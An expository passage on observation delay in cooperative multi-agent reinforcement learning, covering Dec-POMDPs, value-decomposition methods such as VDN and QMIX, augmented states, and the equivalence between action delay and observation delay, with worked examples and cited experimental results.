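# Observation Delay in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

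## Background: how a team of agents learns from a shared reward

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act together for one shared reward. An agent can control a robot, a car or a single unit in a computer game. In the usual models, each agent acts on an observation of the present. Real sensors and networks take time, so an agent may see the world as it was several time steps ago. The *observation delay* is the number of time steps between when a state occurs and when the agent receives the observation of it.

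*Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game of tag in which predators see their prey's position two steps late, so each predator steers toward a spot the prey has already left. The prey is also faster than the predators, so they have to close in from several sides, and the prey can escape if one of them is in the wrong place.

### One agent that sees the whole state

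The basic model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The agent follows a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, and looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

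"Markov" refers to a condition on the states, which Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, express by an equation of this form:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \text{all earlier states and actions}) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Once the agent knows the present state, knowing the past doesn't help it predict what comes next. Whether this holds depends on what the state includes. For a rolling ball, the state needs both position and velocity, because the ball's next position depends on both.

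Many methods use Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on, so an agent with correct Q-values only has to pick the action with the largest one. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates Q-values for a corridor of three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The Q-value of going right is then 0.976 in the middle cell and 0.857 in the left-hand cell.

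A learner does not know these numbers or the transition probabilities behind them. It starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step. In Q-learning the correction, called the temporal-difference (TD) update, is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the state just reached and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The bracket is the *TD error*: the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes one step of real experience. Suppose all estimates in the corridor start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The first successful step from the middle to the right produces a TD error of 1 and lifts that Q-value to 0.1. The next successful step from left to middle earns no reward, but the state it reaches now has some value, so the TD error is 0.09 and the estimate for the left-hand cell rises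 to 0.009. Value spreads backwards from the reward in this way, one state at a time. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the procedure converges for a single agent with full observation, provided that the agent explores properly and the learning rate shrinks.

Larger problems need a neural network in place of the table. A deep Q-network stores past transitions in a replay buffer, draws batches from it, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared TD error. The algorithm computes the target with an older copy of the parameters, $\theta^-$, so that the target does not change with every adjustment.

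### One agent that sees part of the state

A robot with a limited sensor range does not see the full state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent instead receives an observation $o$, whose probability depends on the state and the last action. Observations generally lack the Markov property, since two different states can look the same. The agent therefore has to remember its *history* $h_t$, which contains all the observations it has received and all the actions it has taken so far. Its policy maps histories to actions. Policies that use only the latest observation are popular because they are simple, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

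Histories keep growing. For one agent there is an exact way to compress them, namely the *belief*: the probability distribution over current states that follows from the history, $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. After each action and observation the agent can update it by Bayes' rule,

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

The sum advances the old belief one step through the dynamics, and the factor $O$ reweights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a sensor reports which of two rooms holds an object and is correct 85% of the time. From an even prior, one report of "left" raises the belief in the left-hand room to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for what the agent should do next. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are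 beliefs, though there is a continuum of them.

Computing a belief requires the functions $T$ and $O$, and a reinforcement learner usually has neither. The common substitute for the belief is a recurrent neural network, which processes the observations one by one and updates an internal summary of them. The network has to learn from rewards what that summary should contain.

### A team in which each agent sees its own part

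The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato defines it as a tuple of nine parts, which in slightly different notation are $(N, S, \{A_i\}, \{\Omega_i\}, T, O, R, \gamma, H)$:

- $N$ is the team of $n$ agents, and $S$ contains the possible states, with a probability for each of being the first;
- $A_i$ contains the actions open to agent $i$, and one action per agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$;
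- $\Omega_i$ contains the observations that agent $i$ can receive;
- $T(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})$ is the probability that the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ gives the probability of what the agents then observe;
- $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the one reward that the whole team receives;
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $H$ the horizon, meaning how many steps the task lasts.

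At every step, all agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent receives its own observation. Oliehoek and colleagues stress that the agents do not see one another's actions. A joint policy consists of one policy per agent, each depending only on that agent's history $h_i$.

In a team, an agent would need a joint belief over the state and its teammates' histories, rather than over the state alone. What happens next depends on the teammates' actions, which depend on histories the agent cannot see. Each teammate would likewise need a belief that includes this agent's history.

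Garrido-Merchán gives a one-step example of how much reward a team can lose this way. A victim is behind one of two doors. Each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right with probability 0.8 and must choose a door without knowing the other's signal. The team scores 10 if both choose correctly, −10 if both choose wrongly, and receives a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals would send the rescuers through the same door, for an expected score of 6.0. With a penalty of 2, rescuers who can't see each other's signals do best to follow their own, for an expected score of 5.36. With a penalty of 20, following the same signals yields −0.4, and the best joint policy is to ignore them and always enter one prearranged door, which yields 0.

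Finding the best joint policy is very hard even for a planner who knows the whole model. With a finite horizon, the MDP problem is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time, and the POMDP problem is PSPACE-complete. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the Dec-POMDP problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents, two or more. NEXP is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm for the Dec-POMDP problem therefore exists, and an exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

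Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NEXP-complete, which is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover a huge grid so that all neighbours match. They turn it into a task for two agents. The environment picks two grid positions at random, and each agent sees only one of them and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling. The agents can avoid every loss exactly when a valid tiling exists. The difficulty comes entirely from each agent having to answer without knowing which position the other has seen.

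A deterministic policy specifies an action for every possible observation history. Two agents, each with two actions and two observations, have 16,384 joint policies over three steps, and the same formula gives about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ over five.

Some teams are easier to plan for than others. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify classes of problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P. One property they study is *transition independence*, which means that each agent's part of the state changes only through its own actions. Teams whose agents can block or push one another do not have this property.

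### Training together, acting alone

Learning methods search for joint policies that work well, without guaranteeing that they are optimal. One obvious approach is to have each agent run Q-learning on its own, treating its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. An agent may also be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight, and credit the reward to its own actions.

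The opposite approach merges the team into a single learner that chooses joint actions. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so five agents with ten actions each have 100,000. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) also observed what they call the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, exploration by another tends to lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing. They compare this to a football team in which the weaker striker learns to stop shooting.

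*Centralized training with decentralized execution* falls between the two. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the algorithm can use the true state and every agent's observations and actions. During execution, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato calls this the most common family of methods, adds that nobody seems to have defined it formally, and treats anything an agent will not have during execution as centralized. The split between training and execution also matters for delayed observations, because a simulator has the current state even when the agents do not.

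### VDN and QMIX

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced, give each agent a recurrent network with an output $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ for each of its actions. The value of a joint action is the sum:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

Training minimizes the squared TD error of the team,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i',a_i';\theta^-) - \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i;\theta)\Big)^2\Big],$$

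where $r$ is the shared reward and $h_i'$ the history one step later. No agent has a reward of its own. The gradient of the team's error flows back through the sum into all the networks, and the division of credit among the agents comes out of the training. For this reason $Q_i$ is strictly an *individual utility* and does not estimate any expected return by itself. Only the total does.

The sum makes decentralized action possible. Each term depends on one agent's action, so the team maximizes the total when every agent maximizes its own term. Any method of this kind needs the same consistency between individual and joint choices:

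$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

This is now called the individual-global-max (IGM) condition. It also limits the computation needed for training, because the algorithm can find the best joint action in time proportional to the number of agents.

A sum is sufficient for IGM but stricter than necessary. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced it with a mixing network that only has to be monotonic:

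$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

If raising an agent's utility never lowers the team value, the agents maximize the team value when each takes the action with the highest utility for that agent. The function that combines the utilities, whether a sum or a network, is called the *mixer*.

QMIX enforces monotonicity by keeping the weights of the mixer non-negative, while the biases can take any sign. The weights themselves come from further networks, called hypernetworks, which take the true state $s$ as input and end in an absolute value. The detour has a purpose. A state variable may well raise the team value in one situation and lower it in another, and if it entered the mixer next to the utilities, the monotonic constraint would bind it too. Through the hypernetworks the state can change the weights in any way at all. The loss is again the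 squared TD error, now with the mixer's output:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}',s';\theta^-) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a},s;\theta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

After training, the agents keep their own networks and no longer need the mixer. A longer version of the work, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compares the mixer to a manager who coordinates the learning and exchanges only action values and gradients with the agents.

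Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game to show the benefit of QMIX's extra freedom. Agent 1's first move decides which of two games both agents play next. In the first game, every combination of actions gives a reward of 7. In the second, the team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. VDN must represent the second game's rewards as a sum of two terms, and the closest least-squares fit is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. VDN learned −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51. Since 6.51 is less than 7, it chose the first game and received 7. QMIX learned 0, 1, 1 and 8, so it chose the second game and received 8.

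In the StarCraft battles, QMIX was also the strongest method, most clearly on maps with several types of unit. On two of these maps, VDN did worse than a hand-written rule that uses full observation to make each unit attack the nearest enemy. Much of QMIX's advantage depended on giving its mixer the true state. On mixed-unit maps, a version without this input performed about as well as VDN or slightly better.

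Because its mixer is monotonic, QMIX cannot represent a team value exactly if the best action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment. Partial observability adds a second problem, which Rashid and colleagues discuss in an appendix. An agent can have the same history in two states where different actions are better. Its utilities then rank the two actions in the same order in both states, and no monotonic mixer can reverse that order, even with the true state as input. Delayed observations make such indistinguishable states more common.

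VDN and QMIX are old for this field, and stronger methods exist. Amato writes that VDN often serves as a baseline and counts QPLEX, a later method with a less restrictive mixer, among the best performers in centralized training with decentralized execution. Researchers still use VDN and QMIX to study delay. Fu and colleagues built their 2025 experiments on FT-VDN and FT-QMIX, versions with code-level optimizations that perform significantly better than the originals.

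### The test environments

Those experiments use two common benchmarks. The *particle environments* are small worlds in which agents move among landmarks and obstacles in episodes of 25 steps, scored by reward. In **tag**, three predators chase one faster prey around two obstacles. The prey follows a fixed, pretrained policy, so only the predators learn and the task becomes cooperative. In **spread**, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, and their score depends on the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent. In **reference**, two agents have to reach landmarks of different colours, but each knows only its partner's target, so they must communicate.

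The *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC) uses battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what lies within its sight range, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The usual measure is the share of battles won. The map names give the agents' forces first, then the enemy's. The agents are outnumbered on **3s_vs_5z** (three Stalkers against five Zealots), **5m_vs_6m** (five Marines against six), and **6h_vs_8z** (six Hydralisks against eight Zealots).

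Anything an agent observes, such as a teammate, an opponent or an object, is an *entity*. On 6h_vs_8z, an agent's observation is 78 numbers: 4 for the moves open to it, 6 for each of the eight enemies, 5 for each of the five teammates, and 1 for its own condition. Only the 73 numbers that describe other entities can arrive late.

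## What an observation delay is, and how it hides the present state

With an observation delay of $k$ steps, the agent receives at time $t$ the observation that belongs to time $t-k$. If each observation shows the full state, this means

$$o_t = s_{t-k}.$$

Under a *fixed delay*, $k$ is constant. Under a *random delay*, each observation's delay is drawn from a probability distribution. An episode also needs a rule for what the agent observes in the first steps, because the observation from time 0 does not arrive until step $k$. *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Walsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2007) lets the agent see the initial state until then.

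*Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists several sources of delay that add up, including the processing of raw sensor data, transmission, the computation of the action and its execution. The effect on learning depends on how many time steps the total delay spans, so the same delay in milliseconds can be harmless or serious. A delay of 100 milliseconds is one step for a robot that acts ten times a second and five steps for one that acts fifty times a second.

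The delayed observation is complete and correct, but it describes a past state, and the agent must act in the present one. Several present states can follow from the same received state, and the best action may differ between them. The observations therefore no longer have the Markov property, and the fully observed MDP becomes a POMDP. Wang and colleagues make this explicit by defining a larger hidden state that contains the present state and the last several past ones. Each observation reveals one of these states. Neto (2026) calls delay a "structured form of partial observability" in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*. The structure helps because only the events of the last $k$ steps are hidden, and the agent knows what it did during those steps, whereas in a general POMDP almost anything about the state may be hidden.

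### A target that switches sides

Suppose a target is on the left or the right and switches sides with probability 0.1 at every step. At every step the agent picks a side and earns a reward of 1 if the target is there. An agent that observes the target without delay always earns 1.

An agent with a delay of $k$ steps should pick the side where it last saw the target. Let $q_k$ be the probability that this side is still right. After one more step, a right answer stays right with probability 0.9 and a wrong one becomes right with probability 0.1, so

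$$q_{k+1} = 0.9\,q_k + 0.1\,(1-q_k).$$

Each step multiplies the distance between $q_k$ and one half by 0.8. Since $q_0=1$, the result is

$$q_k = \frac{1 + 0.8^k}{2},$$

which is 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756 for delays of one, two and three steps. At ten steps it is 0.55, and the agent is close to guessing. No policy can do better than this, because the agent has no influence on the target and the last side it saw is all it knows about the present.

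The formula is a case of one that Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, derived for a two-state problem. If the state switches with probability $p \ge 0.5$ and the delay is $m$ steps, the best total discounted reward is

$$\frac{1+(2p-1)^m}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

Setting $p=0.9$ gives the same numbers as above, since a target that switches nine times out of ten is as easy to predict as one that stays nine times out of ten. At $p=1$ the target always switches, so the delay does not reduce the reward. At $p=0.5$ the target is equally likely to switch or stay at each step, and even a one-step delay halves the reward.

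Delay is therefore harmful to the extent that the missing steps are unpredictable, and this also holds when actions affect the state. *Revisiting State Augmentation methods for Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Delays* (Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar, 2021) gives a two-state example in which a one-step delay lowers the best expected reward per step from $p$ to $1-2p(1-p)$, where $p$ measures how reliably the actions work. The reward falls from 0.9 to 0.82 at $p=0.9$ and does not change at $p=1$.

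### The augmented state

When actions change the state, the last received state is not enough to act on. Suppose a robot on a line learns that it was at position 10 three steps ago. If it has since moved right, right and left, and every move succeeded, it is now at 11. If it moved left three times, it is at 7. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to keep its recent actions together with the last state it received:

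$$x_t = (s_{t-k},\, a_{t-k},\, a_{t-k+1},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1}).$$

This is the *augmented state*. (Neto's version of the formula also lists the present state $s_t$, which an agent with an observation delay does not have.)

The augmented state determines the belief. Starting from $s_{t-k}$, the agent applies the transition function once for each action it has taken since, and sums over the states it may have passed through:

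$$b_t(s_t) = \sum_{s_{t-k+1}} \cdots \sum_{s_{t-1}} \;\prod_{j=t-k}^{t-1} T(s_{j+1} \mid s_j, a_j).$$

The formula omits states from before time $t-k$ because the underlying process is Markov. The agent therefore needs only the state at time $t-k$ and the $k$ actions that followed it.

It remains to check that $x_t$ really is the state of an ordinary MDP. When the agent takes action $a_t$, it next receives $s_{t-k+1}$, with probability $T(s_{t-k+1} \mid s_{t-k}, a_{t-k})$. It then drops the oldest action from the list and appends $a_t$. The new augmented state thus depends on the old one and the new action, and on nothing earlier. The expected reward also follows from these two:

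$$\bar R(x_t,a_t) = \sum_{s} b_t(s)\, R(s,a_t).$$

So the delayed problem is an MDP again, and in principle every method for MDPs applies to it. Unusually, the action chosen now has no effect on the states the agent receives until $k$ steps later, when the action has moved to the front of the list.

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, put this old idea in general form for constant and random delays. They showed that the resulting problem without delay differs from the original only in the size of its state space.

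### What the augmented state costs

The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay, which makes both learning and planning harder. There are $|S| \cdot |A|^k$ of them, because each of the last $k$ actions could have been any of the available ones. A problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 12,500 augmented states at a delay of three steps and 1,562,500 at a delay of six. Q-learning with a table has to visit all of them many times. Derman and colleagues proved that policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can need a number of rounds proportional to $|S| \cdot |A|^k$.

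Walsh and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of states in any equivalent MDP must grow exponentially with the delay. In an MDP with $n$ states, any given action can lead to at most $n$ different probability distributions over the next state. They construct a delayed problem in which the different action sequences of length $k$ lead to on the order of $|A|^k$ different distributions, so an equivalent MDP needs at least that many states. They also proved that planning with a constant delay is NP-hard, starting from a problem in which the agent receives no observations for a fixed number of steps and has to commit to a sequence of actions. A long enough delay puts an agent in the same position.

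These are worst cases, and Walsh and colleagues also studied easier ones. If transitions are deterministic, the agent can compute its present state by simulating its last $k$ actions from the last state it received, and then act as it would without delay. Planning takes polynomial time again in this case. Their algorithm, Model Based Simulation, simulates the most likely outcome of each action, which gives the exact state when transitions are deterministic and an approximation when actions sometimes fail.

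They tested it in a W-shaped maze with delays of up to ten steps, where the agent has to find the middle branch and go up. Model Based Simulation quickly became optimal at every delay. Learners in the augmented state space needed too much computation to run beyond a delay of five. "Memoryless" learners, which treat the last received state as the present one, had trouble deciding when to turn upwards and swung between the outer branches. At longer delays, the best of them did much worse than an agent that acts at random. In another task, where a car has to rock its way up a hill, a memoryless learner did almost as well as Model Based Simulation at many delays, because each action changes the car's position and speed only slightly and an old state is still close to the present one.

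Neural networks don't need a separate entry for every augmented state. Nath and colleagues append the past actions to the network's input, which then grows linearly with the delay. With one input for each state and one for each possible action at each step of delay, the example above needs 115 inputs for a three-step delay and 130 for a six-step delay. Their deep Q-network with this input achieved near-optimal rewards under constant and random delays. The network still has to learn what the combinations of actions mean, and Neto notes that longer histories can make learning slower and less efficient.

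Without such help, ordinary methods can fail when the delay is only a few steps. Wang and colleagues tested several of them on simulated walking robots, including soft actor-critic, which trains a policy (the *actor*) with the help of a learned value function (the *critic*). One step of delay substantially lowered the performance of every method, including a recurrent one designed for POMDPs in general, and beyond four steps they failed catastrophically. A new kind of critic in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) only partly offset the damage to soft actor-critic, but it did well when combined with other remedies.

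### When observations arrive out of order

With a fixed delay, the agent receives exactly one observation at every step, always in order. With a random delay, it may receive several observations in a step or none, and an older observation may arrive after a newer one. For example, if the observation from step 4 takes three steps to arrive and the one from step 5 takes one, the agent receives the newer one at step 6 and the older one at step 7.

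An older state that arrives after a newer one does little harm to an agent that observes full states, because the newer state makes it unnecessary and the agent can ignore it. The agent must still know when the newest state occurred, since the number of actions it must add to that state now varies.

When each observation shows only part of the state, a late one can still be valuable. For example, it takes two pictures of a rolling ball to work out its velocity, so a picture that arrives late can still help. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* that, in this case, past actions are no longer enough to turn the delayed problem back into a standard one. The augmented state must also contain every observation still on its way and its arrival time, and the agent must treat these as uncertain too.

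The agent also cannot always update its belief from the previous belief. Karamzade and colleagues give the example of a state variable that records whether the number of ones observed so far is odd or even. If one observation is missing, the belief about the variable is fifty-fifty and no longer contains the count from the other observations. When the missing observation arrives, the agent can use it only if it has stored the others.

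Their remedy is for the agent to store recent observations with their time stamps. When a late one arrives, the agent goes back to the last step before the first missing observation and recomputes its belief from there. For steps whose observations have not arrived, it updates the belief using a learned model of the environment. They built this into Dreamer, a method that learns such a model and trains its policy inside it.

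The experiments used four robot-arm tasks with camera images, in episodes of 50 steps and with delays of around 20 steps. The memoryless method treated the newest available image as current. It pressed a button in 12% of episodes, compared with 91% for the method with the recomputed belief; reached a point in 25%, compared with 100%; and slid a plate in 5%, compared with 45%. Both methods always closed a drawer. An agent can also stand still until it has an up-to-date image, but even with delays of only zero to five steps, this worked for closing the drawer and almost never for the other tasks, because the episodes ended first.

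Results were more mixed on simulated robots with full observations. With delays between 0 and 20 steps, the method was clearly best on two humanoid tasks. But on a running task it scored 2,959, compared with 4,243 for an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, and on a hopping task it scored 1,714, compared with 2,982 for a simpler version of Dreamer that stacks whatever observations have arrived. The advantage of modelling the delay is most convincing when an agent observes only part of the state, as agents in a team normally do.

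### Noise, late rewards and late actions

An observation can also be unreliable because of noise, which makes a sensor sometimes wrong about the present, whereas a delayed sensor is always right about the past. The two can call for different behaviour even when their error rates are the same. In the switching example with a delay of three steps, the last-seen side matches the target's present side 75.6% of the time. If a noisy sensor that reports the present side with the same accuracy replaces the delayed one, two successive reports of "left" raise the probability of "left" to 0.88, because the sensor's errors are independent. Two successive delayed sightings on the left leave it at 0.756, because the older sighting adds nothing, as the derivation of the augmented state showed. The noisy sensor also errs at random times, while the delayed agent is wrong for three steps after each switch,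 unless the target switches back.

Fu and colleagues also distinguish delayed observation from partial observation, although a delay formally makes a problem partially observable. A unit cannot observe an enemy outside its sight range until the enemy comes closer, whereas a delayed observation of an enemy still reaches the unit, but late.

*Reward delay* means that the reward for an action reaches the learner some steps after the action earned it. This can disturb training. Once training is over, the delay does not affect how well the policy performs, because a finished policy does not use rewards.

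If an agent sees its rewards immediately, they may reveal the state that the delay is supposed to hide. In the switching example, an agent that picks left and immediately receives 0 knows that the target was on the right at that moment. Its information is now one step old instead of three, and it can be right 90% of the time. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) prevents this by delaying each reward along with the state it belongs to, and Walsh and colleagues do the same. In a Dec-POMDP, the agents' histories contain no rewards, so a training algorithm can use undelayed rewards without revealing the hidden state to the agents.

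*Action delay* is the closest relative of observation delay. The agent sees the present state, but its action takes effect only $k$ steps later:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\, a_{t-k}),$$

where $a_{t-k}$ is the action chosen at time $t-k$. Until then the chosen actions wait in a queue. If the agent in the switching example sees the target without delay but has to choose a side three steps ahead, it is again right 75.6% of the time.

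### Observation and action delay admit the same joint policies

For a single agent, the equality in the switching example follows from Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht's reduction, which implies that observation delay and action delay pose the same problem, provided that the task never ends and rewards arrive no earlier than observations. It was unclear whether the same was true of a team until Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) proved it for Dec-POMDPs in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

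In their theorem, each agent $i$ has its own constant delay $k_i$. Every joint policy under action delay has a matching joint policy under observation delay of the same lengths, and vice versa. The two policies produce exactly the same probabilities for all sequences of states, actions and observations. The best achievable return is therefore the same too, for a task of any length and whether the team sums, averages or discounts its rewards.

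The proof depends on labelling each action by the time at which it takes effect. For an action that takes effect at time $t$, the agent can use the history

$$h_i^{(t,k_i)} = (o_{i,0},\dots,o_{i,t-k_i};\; a_{i,0},\dots,a_{i,t-1}),$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the action that takes effect at time $j$. Take a delay of three steps and the action for step 10. Under observation delay, the agent chooses it at step 10. It has observations up to step 7 and remembers its actions up to step 9. Under action delay, it has to choose at step 7. It again has observations up to step 7, and it has already chosen the actions for steps 7, 8 and 9, which are waiting in the queue. The information is identical, so the same policies are available in both cases.

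The rest of the proof writes out the probability of a whole trajectory:

$$P(s_0)\prod_{t} O(\mathbf{o}_t \mid s_t,\mathbf{a}_{t-1})\; T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) \prod_{i} \pi_i\big(a_{i,t}\mid h_i^{(t,k_i)}\big).$$

The functions $O$ and $T$ belong to the environment and do not depend on when an agent made its choice. The policies $\pi_i$ receive the same histories under both kinds of delay. Since every factor is the same, the product is also the same.

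The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Every action is available in every state, and queued actions take effect in the order in which the agent chose them. An action that turns out to be impossible can simply have no effect.
- Each agent acts on its own history alone, and its policy does not depend on the clock time at which it makes the choice.
- Observations depend only on the state and on actions that have already taken effect. If an agent could look into a teammate's queue, it would know that teammate's future actions, which do not even exist yet under observation delay.
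- Both kinds of delay start with the same information. In particular, an agent with an action delay can fill its queue with actions from its own policy before the episode begins.

If an agent has both an action delay and an observation delay, the two therefore add up. For example, an agent with an action delay of two steps and an observation delay of three chooses each action two steps before it takes effect, when its newest observation is already three steps old. This is equivalent to having an observation delay of five. Similarly, a team in which some agents observe late and others act late is equivalent to a team with only observation delays.

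All this applies to policies that use the full history. Sintes and colleagues also proved that each agent can use its own augmented state instead of its history if it fully observes its own part of the state and the team has transition independence. Without transition independence, this replacement is no longer guaranteed to work.

### Why learning still differs

Even when the same policies are available, a learning algorithm may not find them equally easily. Under observation delay, an action takes effect at once. If rewards are not delayed, the next reward results from that action, so the ordinary TD update pairs the action and reward correctly.

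Under action delay, the ordinary update credits rewards to the wrong choices. Suppose again that the delay in the switching example is three steps. At step 10 the agent chooses "left" for step 13, but the reward it receives at step 10 depends on what it chose at step 7. The ordinary update credits that reward to the choice made at step 10. Sintes and colleagues show that the resulting sequence of updates is the same as under an observation delay with an additional reward delay of $k$ steps.

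For a single tabular agent with a correct augmented state, the mistake should slow learning but not prevent it. The augmented state includes the queue, so the misplaced reward has the same expected value whichever action the agent chooses now and doesn't bias the choice. The action's own consequence reaches its Q-value through the values of later states. This takes longer because the consequence must propagate back over $k$ extra steps, and each extra step required more visits in the first section's corridor.

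The repair is to wait. The learner stores each choice with its augmented state, and updates its value $k$ steps later, when the choice takes effect and earns its reward. If $c_t$ is the choice made at time $t$, the update at time $t$ becomes

$$Q(x_{t-k},c_{t-k}) \leftarrow Q(x_{t-k},c_{t-k}) + \alpha\Big[r_t + \gamma \max_{c'} Q(x_{t-k+1},c') - Q(x_{t-k},c_{t-k})\Big].$$

Sintes and colleagues tested this with two Q-learning agents on a 7 × 7 grid. Each agent has its own target, every step carries a penalty of 1, and the team receives 10 when both agents are on their targets. One agent had no delay and the other had a delay of three steps. With the realigned update, learning under action delay became as efficient as under observation delay. The update requires storing the last $k$ choices. It can also bias methods such as SARSA, which learn the value of the policy they are currently following,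 because the stored choices come from an older version of the policy by the time the update happens. This bias grows with the delay.

Late rewards cause a similar misalignment under observation delay. Storing the transitions repairs that too, but the learner must also collect the rewards that arrive after the episode ends. In the same grid, the reward of 10 is the last one the team earns. If rewards arrive three steps late and training stops when the episode does, the learner never receives it. Sintes and colleagues found that missing these late rewards severely degraded learning, and that learning recovered fully when the learner waited for them and matched them with the right actions.

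The other practical difference is in the first few steps. The theorem assumes a "warm start", in which agents with an action delay fill their queues in advance. Many real systems instead have a *cold start*, in which the agent does nothing until its first chosen action takes effect. An agent with an observation delay can always imitate this by waiting for $k$ steps, but an agent in a cold start cannot act at step 0. With a cold start, the joint policies available under action delay are therefore a strict subset of those available under observation delay. On an open 7 × 7 grid with delays of zero and three steps, Sintes and colleagues measured a final average return of −1 under observation delay and under action delay with a warm start, and −4 with a cold start. The return was 3 lower with a cold start because one agent could not move for three steps.

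Observation delay is easier to learn in than action delay and more general at a cold start, so it makes sense to train under it and then transfer the policy to action delay. Sintes and colleagues tried this on Multiwalker, a simulation in which two-legged robots carry a package together. Two walkers shared one policy, which received the last observation and the actions taken since. For each delay, they trained the policy under observation delay for 20 million steps and then tested it under action delay without further training. (The main text gives 300 test episodes, but the list of settings gives 100.) The average return fell only very slightly in the transfer, while longer delays lowered it under both kinds of delay. A return of about 150 means that the walkers regularly reach the goal, 0 that they stand without advancing, and −110 that they fail completely.

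Transferring a fixed policy does not require transition independence, which the walkers lack. The theorem already covers a policy that reads only the end of its history, because such a policy is still a function of the history. Transition independence matters for whether such a policy can be optimal. Sintes and colleagues take the result as a sign that transfer can work without transition independence, but the test mainly confirms, in one environment, that the equivalence holds in a working implementation.

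### Three papers that seem to disagree

Before the proof existed, researchers disagreed about whether the single-agent equivalence result holds for teams. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments*, cite that result, treat only action delay, and expect their algorithm and conclusions to carry over to observation delay. Fu and colleagues write that the equivalence theorem "cannot hold" in multi-agent systems, because the agents' action delays are independent of one another and each agent's actions can influence the global state. They mean the version by Wang and colleagues, which states that only the sum of all delays matters to a single agent, whether the delay is fixed or not.

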